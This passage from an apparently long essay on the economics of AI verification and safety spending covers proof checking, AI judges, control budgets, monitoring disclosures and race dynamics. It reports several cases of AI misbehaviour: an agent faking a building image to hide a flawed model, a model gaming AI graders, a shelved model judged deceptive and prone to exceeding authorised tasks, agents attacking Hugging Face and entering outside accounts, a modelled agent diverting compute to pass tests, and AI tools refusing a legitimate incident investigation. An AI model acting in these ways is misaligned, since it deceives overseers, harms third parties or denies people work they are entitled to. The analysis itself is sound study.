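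Until recently, people had to write most such proofs, at great expense. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about four and a half hours for each line of code, which few companies would pay for when building something like an online shop.

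Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a software verification company, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes the steps. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to try to make it crash, and turned them into precise specifications. It then wrote proofs that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions, and a separate program called Rocq checked the proofs. Where Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and proved the corrected version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, so ordinary testing was unlikely to find it.

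The comparison with seL4 is too favorable to the new project, because the seL4 proof covers what the system does as a whole, while Claude's proofs cover narrower properties of single-threaded programs in a simplified model of Linux. Claude's proofs hold only for the properties, inputs and assumptions they state. Still, a company that could never have afforded a proof may now be able to afford a narrow one.

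Mathematics shows more clearly how little work checking can take. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, and verifying it took months of painstaking work, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude in about six weeks. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, and is probably too long for any person to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit behind Lean declared full confidence in the proof a day after the announcement.

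The proof has been checked, but the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, says that no human understands it yet. He considers it very probably correct. A company often needs to know only that a proof is correct. For example, it can rely on a proof that its refund software never pays out more than the purchase price, even if no one there can follow the argument.

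### Stating what the work should do

Checking a proof by machine takes little work, but first somebody has to say what the proof should establish. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that mathematics has had well-established rules for centuries, while software is messier and its designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. The statement being proved also has to describe the real program. The software company Category Labs reports in *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* that it proved a property of some balance checks it was designing, but the proof covered a model of the checks rather than the actual code. The company later had to prove that the code matched the model. Working on the original proof was still worthwhile, because it exposed a bug in the design within a few weeks.

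An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how much a stated requirement is worth. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs in which software broke a rule it should have followed. Claude Mythos 5 received the source code, sometimes with the broken rule and sometimes without:

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
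|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |

Knowing the rule roughly doubled the number of bugs found by one method and more than doubled it for the other. So a company's experts may use their time better by writing down what a program must never do than by reading its code. The experiment overstates the practical gain, though, because the researchers already knew which rule each bug had broken.

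Models are also getting better at working out the rules for themselves. Without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models may have memorised some of the bugs from their training data. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised when asked, the three models found none, one and five. This smaller improvement still suggests that AI can take over some checking that people once thought depended on an expert's grasp of the code.

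Writing a requirement takes even less effort per task when many tasks share it. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes translating material from Rocq into Lean, where every translation must mean the same as the original. People define that condition once, so the human effort stays constant however many translations the AI produces. Theorem reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification. It sells verification and chose a task well suited to it, so other work will probably gain less.

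A shop can use a program to compare every refund with the price paid. It is much harder to check whether an instruction such as "be generous to customers who have had a bad experience" was followed, because two experienced employees might disagree about a particular case. If the shop replaced that instruction with "refund anyone who complains twice", a program could check compliance perfectly, but customers would soon learn to complain twice to get a refund.

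### Work that needs a judge

Some work, such as research, has no requirement precise enough for a machine to check, so someone who knows the field has to judge the result. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers think agents still lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review before anyone scales it up.

*How close is AI to taking my job*, from the research group Epoch AI, argues for judging AI on realistic tasks more often, especially because standard benchmarks all seem to be running into the same bottlenecks. Its author picked three tasks that people at Epoch AI had already done and tried to get the best available agents to do them. A trial like this takes expert time, because someone who knows the job has to go through each result.

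Having an AI grade the work could reduce spending on experts, but the AI judge tried on the Remote Labor Index gave scores that were far too high. The index is a test built on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators normally decide whether a paying client would accept the work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the AI judge's score was almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Claude Opus 4.8. The people who ran the test explained that a fair judge has to open the files in professional software and use it competently, which the agents doing the work are bad at. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model was flawed. The judge would have had to open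 and inspect the model to notice.

Checkers that share an agent's weaknesses can make its work look better than it is. Suppose an agent gets 10 tasks in 100 wrong. A checker that catches nine of the errors passes 91 results, one of them bad. A checker with the same blind spots as the agent might catch only four and pass 96 results, six of them bad. A manager seeing the higher pass rate might conclude that the agent had improved. Running the second checker again would help little, because it would probably miss the same six errors.

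Catalini and colleagues include a "correlation penalty" in their model, which makes agents drift away from people's wishes much faster when AI does the checking. They assume that the penalty is large. The freelance test supports them for work that needs professional software. Training could make matters worse. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi judges that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

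Proof checkers are also software, but they have this problem far less. A language model works by statistical patterns, while Lean applies fixed logical rules. Lean's core also exists in several independently written versions, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The penalty therefore depends on how similar the checker is to the worker. For work that no proof can cover, an AI judge can still be useful in a smaller role. The judge in the freelance test overrated the models but ranked them in the right order, so a company could use an AI judge to compare agents and pay people to grade a sample of the work to measure how good the agents are.

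### Who does the checking that remains

The work of checking does not always fall on whoever produced the output. In May 2026, Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic had used its Mythos model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of them rated high or critical. Anthropic and six outside firms had assessed 1,752 of these serious flaws, about 28%, and confirmed more than 90% of those they assessed. The confirmed reports then went to the software's maintainers, who became a major bottleneck because they had to process each report and repair the code. Mythos had made finding flaws easy for Anthropic but created a great deal of work for the maintainers. Anthropic also joined a project to help them sort the reports.

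Organisations with more resources coped better. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners in Anthropic's security programme, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, confirmed at least 129,000 vulnerabilities from April to July. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software from April to October. The figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that checking can expand quickly where a company has security staff and owns the code.

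In offices, colleagues often have to redo poor AI-generated work. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford University laboratory. Forty percent had received poor AI-generated work in the previous month that they or a colleague had to spend time redoing. The survey's organisers put the loss at $9 million a year for a workforce of 10,000, which is $900 a person, or 15 hours at $60 an hour. The survey relies on workers' memories and predates the current models, so it is weak evidence about today's costs. Still, the sender's own productivity figures would not include the time colleagues spend redoing the work.

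Scarce expert checking can become a business, and Catalini and colleagues expect firms to compete on their ability to certify and insure what agents do. But a company will pay for checking only if the errors it prevents are expensive enough, and better agents make this less likely. If nobody checks, errors cost the company an average of (1 − p) × L hours per task. An accurate check costs v + (1 − p) × h. Checking is therefore the cheaper choice only when:

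v < (1 − p) × (L − h)

If a bad result on the three-hour task causes a loss of ten hours, a check is worth up to 3.8 hours for an agent that succeeds 46% of the time. That is longer than the task takes, so the company would either check the result or do the work by hand. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, a check is worth at most 21 minutes. If a proper check takes an hour, the company will save money by skipping it and accepting one bad result in 20. L includes only the losses that the company bears, so if half of the ten hours fall on somebody else, checking the 95% agent is worth only six minutes to the company.

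## What companies spend on safety for their own benefit

A company can decide whether to check a single piece of work by comparing the cost of the check with the loss it prevents. Setting a whole budget for controls is harder because the returns usually shrink as spending grows. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published the standard model of this budget decision in 2002. Their model is about protecting information from attackers, but the same reasoning applies to AI agents.

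### How much one company should spend

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a company would lose L dollars in a security breach. The probability of a breach is v if the company buys no extra security, and falls to S if it spends z dollars. The company chooses z to make this as large as possible:

net benefit = (v − S) × L − z

A company's net benefit from safety spending is the reduction in its expected loss minus the cost of the spending. The company benefits most when the last dollar it spends reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

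Suppose a breach would cost $1 million and has a 20% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $200,000. Suppose also that spending works like this:

S = v / (αz + 1), with α = 0.0001 per dollar

The first $10,000 halves the chance of a breach, to 10%. The next $10,000 only brings it down to 6.7%.

| Spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
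| $0 | 20% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $10,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| $34,700 | 4.5% | $44,700 | $79,400 |
| $100,000 | 1.8% | $18,200 | $118,200 |

The company does best by spending about $34,700, or 17% of the expected loss. It still faces a 4.5% chance of losing $1 million, and accepts that risk because reducing it further would cost more than it saved.

Gordon and Loeb studied two families of formulas for S. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains that, for both families, the best spending is never more than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. It is often much less. With the formula in the example, it can't exceed 25%, and it is zero when the expected loss is below $10,000, because even the first dollar spent would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012)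 also points out that extra protection may not be worth buying for companies that are already fairly secure.

### Using the 37% rule for AI agents

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the rule to controls on agents. It advises a company to add up the expected harm from all its agent's actions and spend no more than about a third of that on controls. These include human review, automatic cut-offs that halt the agent, and records that trace what it did. The company needs those records to estimate the harm, so it has to pay for logging before it can work out what its other controls are worth.

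The 37% rule can mislead a company that is buying controls for agents. Gordon and Loeb assumed that a company can buy security in any amount, with each dollar achieving less than the one before, but many controls for agents come as a single purchase. The two monitors in the earlier example cost $426 a day and caught about 8.6 of 10 harmful actions. If each harmful action costs the company $100, its expected loss without the monitors is $1,000 a day, and their price is 43% of that. A company following the rule would not buy them, although they would prevent about $860 of losses a day and leave it about $434 better off.

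The rule also assumes that the company finds the best set of measures for every possible budget, as *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) notes. This is hard for a company that has just deployed its first agent.

Attackers are a bigger problem because they respond to what the company does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also decides how much to invest. In that model, a company may do best to spend as much as the full potential loss, which in the example would be $1 million instead of $34,700. The 37% rule is therefore better suited to an agent's accidental errors than to thieves who repeatedly try to trick it into paying refunds.

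A company acting only for its own benefit will also exclude outsiders' losses from its estimate, as the refund shop did when it considered a second check on account changes.

### A developer and its competing customers

Gordon and Loeb consider a company that decides alone how much to spend on security, but an AI deployer's risk also depends on how well the developer trained the model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that sells access to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. "Safety investment" means paying for extra training data that makes such accidents rarer. Only the deployers bear the losses from accidents, through damaged reputations or fines.

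The game has four stages:

1. The developer chooses how much safety training to pay for.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer chooses how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers compete by choosing how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

Each party anticipates what will happen in the later stages, so Tsoy solves the game from the last stage to the first.

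A deployer's cost for each unit it sells, apart from the fee, is:

cost = a + b / N^β

N = k + n^ρ

N is the effective amount of safety training, to which the deployer contributes k and the developer contributes n. The cost with a perfectly trained model would be a, which includes ordinary production costs. The second term is the extra cost of accidents that more training could prevent, where b sets its size and β sets how fast it falls as training increases. This has the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas, so the returns to training shrink in the same way.

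The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because data that a travel agency collects about its own bookings suits its chatbot better than the developer's general data. If ρ is 0.5, 100 batches of the developer's data are worth only 10 of the agency's own, but they help every agency.

Tsoy finds that each deployer aims for a target level of N and buys only what the developer hasn't supplied. If the target is 30 and the developer's training is worth 10, each deployer adds 20. If the developer's training becomes worth 20, each deployer adds 10, and N is still 30. The developer's extra spending saves the deployers money but doesn't make their chatbots safer unless it raises the value of the training above 30.

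### Why deployers may spend more than is good for their industry

A deployer that reduces its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. In a hypothetical example, a travel agency spends $100,000 on safety training, which saves it $80,000 in accident costs and wins it $50,000 of profit from other agencies. The agency is $30,000 better off, but the industry is $20,000 worse off, because the $50,000 came from other agencies. Every agency has the same reason to spend, so they all do, and the profits they take from one another largely cancel out.

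Tsoy's formulas show how large this effect could be. Tsoy measures how similar the deployers' products are on a scale from 0 to 1, where products near 1 are almost interchangeable. With β set to 1, five deployers and a similarity of 0.5, the deployers' target is 53% higher than the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. At a similarity of 0.8, it is 91% higher. With only two deployers and a similarity of 0.5, it is 15% higher.

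Spending above the level that maximises industry profit may still benefit customers, who gain when competing firms have lower costs. Tsoy also compares the deployers' target with the level that maximises market welfare, which is profits plus the benefit customers get from what they buy. With five deployers, the target is about 3% below that level at a similarity of 0.5 and about 9% above it at 0.8. This measure leaves out direct harm to customers from accidents, so the 9% figure does not show that the deployers spend more than is best for society.

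Competition does not always increase safety spending. More competitors reduce each deployer's sales and profits, which lowers its safety target. Making the products more similar lowers the target at first and raises it only once they are already fairly close substitutes.

### Why the developer may spend less

A developer pays for safety training before it negotiates fees with deployers, and it earns a return only if the training lets it charge more. Each deployer agrees to a fee equal to only part of what the model is worth to it, so the developer bears the full cost of the training but receives only part of the benefit.

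Suppose a batch of training data costs the developer $1,000 and a deployer $8,000. There are five deployers, their target is 30, ρ is 0.5, and the developer has enough bargaining power to get half of any gain.

| Developer buys | Worth to each deployer | Developer's cost | Total saved by deployers | Developer's half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 batches | 10 of its own batches | $100,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
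| 400 batches | 20 of its own batches | $400,000 | $800,000 | $400,000 |

Going from 100 batches to 400 would cost the developer $300,000 and save the deployers $400,000, a net gain of $100,000 for the industry. But the developer would collect only $200,000 more in fees, so it stops at 100. The deployers would be better off if they jointly paid the developer to do more, but in Tsoy's model each one bargains separately.

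The developer's low spending wastes money here, because five companies separately collect data that one could have collected more cheaply for all of them. It doesn't make the chatbots less safe, because each deployer still tops up its training to 30. With many more deployers, the developer could earn more in fees from the same data, and might train the model so well that the deployers added nothing. Any shortfall in the developer's spending would then make the chatbots less safe.

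The type of fee also affects the deployer's sales. Under Tsoy's token-based fee, the developer charges for each token the deployer uses and profits from a mark-up on the price. The mark-up makes each sale more expensive for the deployer, which then loses business to its rivals. Under the subscription-based fee, the deployer pays the running cost of its tokens plus a fixed sum, and the fixed sum doesn't affect how much it sells.

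With five deployers and a similarity of 0.5, each dollar the developer earns from a token mark-up costs the deployer about $1.17 in profit. The developer gets about 43% of the gain from its safety training and buys about 73 batches, compared with 50% and 100 batches under a subscription. Subscriptions therefore give the developer more profit and more reason to invest in safety.

### What regulation does in Tsoy's model

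A minimum safety level for deployers changes nothing if it is below the level they already aim for. If it is higher, they spend more to reach it, and the developer spends at least as much as before. A strict minimum can reduce profits so much that deployers give up using the model.

Setting a minimum for the developer may improve safety less than a regulator expects. In the example, a rule requiring 400 batches would make the industry $100,000 better off, but the deployers would cut their own training and the chatbots would be only as safe as before. The rule would make them safer only if it required more than 900 batches. The developer would then pay over $900,000 and recover about $600,000 through higher fees. If its other profits didn't cover the difference, it would leave the market.

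Regulators can also raise the level of safety that deployers aim for by increasing fines for accidents, but this reduces profits. Subsidies for safety training can raise both safety and profits, at the taxpayer's expense. The subsidy should go to the deployers if they are still adding safety training of their own, and otherwise to the developer. Moving part of the existing liability for accidents from the deployers to the developer would not affect safety spending, because the developer would recover the money through higher fees.

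In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, weak safety regulation can reduce safety investment. Tsoy does not find this effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler cost formula and lack of competing deployers. Because the two theoretical models give different results, a regulator has little basis for assuming that a weak rule is harmless.

Tsoy's model has other limits. In the model, all deployers are alike, enforcement is perfect, and the AI lowers costs too little for any deployer to drive the others out of business. The model covers ordinary errors, which become steadily rarer with more training data, but not catastrophes. Nobody has estimated its parameters using data from real companies, and the numbers used here are only illustrations.

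The model also covers only safety training, which is a fixed cost, whereas much of the cost of monitors and reviewers grows with the agent's workload. A developer could still spread the cost of designing a good monitor over many deployers, but not the cost of running it.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic has published one of the few figures on how a leading developer divides its resources. In September 2026, it proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers report how much of their research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that computing power is among the easiest inputs to verify.

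In the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Safety work includes areas such as alignment (making models behave as people intend), interpretability (studying how they work inside) and evaluations. The share was 12% for research computing that AI agents directed.

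Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and acknowledges that some safety research depends more on people than on computing. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers uses very little computing, so safety's share of the staff could be well above 6%. But one week may not be typical. Some safety work also improves the product, since a model that does what people intend is easier to sell, and Anthropic would probably pay for that work even if it cared only about revenue.

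A draft securities filing for Anthropic's planned share sale, which Reuters reviewed in September, gave no figure for safety research and described the returns on safety investment as unclear (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between computing, expensive staff and safety. It also said it believed that building trustworthy AI was a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it".

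Anthropic's public filing of October 26 lists several losses that would give it a selfish reason to spend on safety. If it discovers a dangerous ability after releasing a model, it might have to withdraw, retrain or modify the model "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also reports the risk of lawsuits, which insurance might not fully cover. Such losses belong in L, the loss term in Gordon and Loeb's model, but investors cannot calculate a sensible budget from them without probabilities or amounts.

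Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* quotes a warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. Anthropic would therefore face this risk even if its own controls were perfect, and its safety spending protects its rivals to some extent, though it cannot charge them for the benefit.

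Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It could easily afford more safety researchers, although its commitments to buy computing are several times larger than its cash. Zvi thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety in the public filing. That may reflect what investors want to hear as much as what the company will do, so the share prospectus is weak evidence about its safety budget either way.

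### When safety delays a release

Delaying a release for safety reasons can cost a developer a lot of money, even if it buys nothing. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved it because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

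OpenAI has not said what the decision cost. The main cost of such a delay is lost profit, which doesn't appear in any safety budget. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new model would earn $200 million a month and has a 5% chance of causing an incident that would cost the developer $3 billion. If another month's work reduces that chance to 1%, it saves the developer an expected $120 million, which is $80 million less than the delay costs. A developer that cared only about its own profits would release the model now. OpenAI's decision to wait suggests it expected a larger loss from releasing the model, or was not thinking only of profit.

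Tsoy's model has no release dates, so it misses one way competition can discourage safety. A travel agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs and takes customers from its rivals, but a developer that holds back a model for safety reasons may lose customers to rivals that release theirs. Anthropic said in its draft filing that new models drive customers' usage, and hence its revenue. Some analysts and experts told Reuters that no leading developer would slow down if doing so gave rivals an advantage. OpenAI's shelved release is a counterexample, at least for a short delay. Competition is more likely to encourage safety work that doesn't delay a release.

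### What the figures leave out

Anthropic's 6% is a share of research computing and doesn't measure its spending on controls around deployed systems. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the computing as going to "safety monitoring", but Infobae's examples are research and evaluations. The figure also leaves out staff, outside auditors and profits lost to delays.

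Anthropic has published some facts about how it monitors its own agents, but not what the monitoring costs. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that a monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, which comes to over 21,000 blocks among the more than a billion decisions that month. A second system reviewed the agents' records afterwards and flagged one or two in every thousand. About 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. If each case took an hour, reviewing them would require slightly more than one full-time employee, so most of the cost was probably in computing and engineering.

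Developers' accounts would be more informative if they separated research from deployed controls. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers regularly disclose how they use their computing and that independent auditors check the figures. In their hypothetical example, a developer uses 64% of its computing for research that makes models more capable, 4% for other research, including safety, and 4% to run safeguard classifiers. If all of the "other research" were safety work, the developer could truthfully report that about 6% of its research computing went to safety. That figure would leave out the classifiers, which use as much computing as the safety research.

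Ordinary financial figures don't show how much AI companies spend on safety. Epoch AI divides spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else. None of these categories is specific to safety, and Anthropic's staff costs are not available separately.

A deployer's spending is even harder to measure because it is spread across departments. The refund shop would pay its reviewers through the customer-service payroll and cover its monitor in the cloud computing bill, while the engineers who test the agent would probably spend most of their time on other work. Unless someone added up these costs, the shop itself would not know how much it spent to control its agent.

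## Losses that fall on others, and why they lead to too little spending

The company in the Gordon and Loeb example had a 20% chance of losing $1 million and did best by spending about $34,700 on controls. Suppose the same failure would also cost people outside the company $4 million. The company's own loss is still $1 million, so its best budget is still about $34,700. Counting everyone's losses, a failure costs $5 million, and the best budget is $90,000.

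| Spending on controls | Chance of failure | Company's spending plus expected loss | Outsiders' expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $34,700 | 4.5% | $79,400 | $178,900 | $258,300 |
| $90,000 | 2% | $110,000 | $80,000 | $190,000 |

The larger budget would leave the company about $30,600 worse off and save outsiders about $98,900. The outsiders could in principle pool $40,000 to pay the company to spend more, and still be about $58,900 better off. But they rarely know beforehand that they will be harmed, and each may have only a little at stake.

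The total loss is five times the company's own loss, but the best budget for everyone is only 2.6 times the company's, because each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The company's smaller budget still leaves the chance of failure more than twice as high as it would be under the best budget.

### Who paid when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI agents harming a company that had no part in running them. METR found that roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI also acknowledged that an agent had entered accounts at four other services (Quartz, 2026).

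Hugging Face had to detect the intrusion, contain it and work out what had happened. It disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The safeguards on other companies' AI products made Hugging Face's investigation of the attack harder. Jacobs (2026), in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, reports that commercial AI tools refused to process the attack code because they couldn't tell an investigation from an attack. Hugging Face instead ran an open model on its own systems to review more than 17,000 actions. Those refusals were false alarms that burdened the victim of someone else's failure, so controls can cause external losses as well as prevent them.

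OpenAI had a large bill too. By early August it had used three million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour) to search more than seven billion logs. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports expert estimates that the computing was worth $4 million to $15 million, probably around $7 million. The computing may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget, which would have delayed research. OpenAI also bore the burden of the training pause and the extra monitoring that followed.

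Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for full records of the agents' actions and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. He did not ask for cash and did not plan to sue. With about 200 employees, Hugging Face had neither the resources nor the desire to fight long court cases against the largest developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). In early August, Delangue said only that the two companies were having good talks. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote about them.

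The $100 million is about 14 times the likely cost of OpenAI's investigation, though it doesn't measure the damage, since the computing would help developers and researchers well beyond Hugging Face. A developer that expects to pay a sum like that would find much more monitoring worth buying than one that doesn't.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that before the attack, OpenAI closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". This is consistent with a company weighing the cost of monitoring against its own losses, but also with one misjudging which workloads were risky. Some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment. A single incident can't show which explanation is right, since even a company that spent the full $90,000 in the table would fail 2% of the time.

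### When one company's protection depends on another's

Hugging Face's safety depended partly on how carefully OpenAI ran its tests. Economists call this interdependent security, after a 2003 paper by Kunreuther and Heal. *Interdependent Security* builds its model around airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but it usually has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 began its journey in Malta and reached the plane in a transferred bag.

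The model has two identical companies. Each has a probability p of causing its own loss, which it can remove by buying a control. If the other company has no control, there is also a probability q that a loss spreads from there, and the first company can do nothing about it. Suppose p is 0.2, q is 0.3, the loss is $1 million and the control costs $170,000. Each company's expected cost is then:

| | Other company has the control | Other company doesn't |
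|---|---|---|
| Buys the control | $170,000 | $470,000 |
| Doesn't buy it | $200,000 | $440,000 |

The $440,000 is the company's expected loss of $200,000 from its own failure plus $240,000 from outside, which reflects a 30% chance of a $1 million loss in the 80% of cases where its own failure hasn't already caused one.

A company that buys the control saves $30,000 if the other company has it and loses $30,000 if the other doesn't. It is therefore stable for both companies to buy or for neither to buy, but each is $270,000 worse off if neither does. Even a careful, well-informed company can get stuck in the worse outcome.

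This is because Kunreuther and Heal assume a company can suffer the loss only once. An unprotected neighbour has a 30% chance of passing on the loss, so the company's own control makes a difference only 70% of the time. That cuts the control's value from $200,000 to $140,000, which is less than it costs. With ten unprotected neighbours, each posing an independent 30% chance, the control would be worth less than $6,000.

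The assumption fits a breach that destroys a company's reputation, but not a refund agent that sends out wrong $100 payments, because those losses add up. When losses add up, the control is worth $200,000 to each company whatever the other does, so both buy it. They would still undervalue it, because neither counts the losses its control prevents at the other company.

A small subsidy can be enough to escape the bad outcome. If a government paid one company $31,000 towards the control, that company would buy it whatever the other did. The other would then find the control worth buying at full price, and together they would save $540,000. A later paper, *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003), works out when a change by some participants tips the rest in this way, allowing for differences between participants. Once the rest have followed, nobody has a reason to dismantle the protection,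 according to Wharton Magazine's *At Risk*.

If the control cost $300,000, neither company would buy it even if the other had, because its own risk is only $200,000. Yet both would be better off if both bought it, since $300,000 is less than $440,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. At $170,000, each company would buy the control if it were confident that the other would too, but at $300,000 each would break a promise to buy it, so somebody has to enforce the promise.

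### Races to release

Developers deciding whether to delay a model can face the same dilemma. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost a developer $200 million in profit and reduced its expected loss from an incident by $120 million. Suppose there are two such developers. Of the $200 million, $50 million is lost because sales start later, and $150 million because customers move to the rival. Compared with both releasing now, each developer's gain or loss is:

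| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | +$70 million | −$80 million |
| Releases | +$150 million | $0 |

Each developer does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and both miss out on $70 million. Most of the cost of waiting alone is profit that goes to the rival, and that part disappears if both wait. This makes a joint delay worthwhile even without counting losses to outsiders. If an incident would also cost outsiders $12 billion, each developer's delay would save outsiders an expected $480 million. The table leaves out the loss to customers, who would go without a better model for a month.

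The Stanford economist Charles Jones also describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Gilson (2026) quotes him describing each developer's reasoning as "Even if I slow down, whatever happens is going to happen." This is close to the airline's reasoning about screening bags. A developer's restraint protects it less when another developer could cause the same disaster.

OpenAI acted alone in pausing some of its training, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was important to start building tools to coordinate such pacing "across labs and across countries", according to Forlini. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much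 stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The table shows how a developer could sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone. But an established developer might ask for the same rule to keep out newcomers, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The argument for a common rule is also weaker if the rule binds only some developers, because those developers would be waiting while a rival went ahead with its release, which is the worst outcome for them in the table.

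### How prices can restrain an agent

The models so far treat failures as accidents or attacks. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) is by Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, and gives his own views. He studies agents that use their owner's computing power for something the owner doesn't want, which he calls diversion, and asks whether ordinary market prices limit it.

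A company in the model installs an amount A of AI capacity. Its agent uses a of it for useful work and diverts b to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without writing software that works. The agent chooses b to maximise:

m × profit(a) + ψ × log(1 + b / b₀)

The first term is the profit the company expects to keep, where m allows for the risk of a disaster that hits everyone. The second term is a "proxy score" from the unauthorised task. The agent gives this score a weight of ψ (psi), and b₀ sets how quickly the reward from each extra unit of diversion shrinks. The owner knows all this but can't enforce how the agent uses the capacity.

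Diversion reduces the agent's profit, and market prices make that loss larger. If agents everywhere divert more, companies have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable, which gives agents more reason to use capacity as intended. Pinter calls this effect price discipline.

In one of his illustrations, halving the useful capacity raises the profit from one more unit of it by about 74%. The rise would still be about 59% if wages stayed the same, because useful capacity would be scarcer. Falling wages therefore add to the restraint, but most of it comes from scarcity. The mechanism works only if the agent gives some weight to the company's profit.

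### How shared risk weakens the restraint

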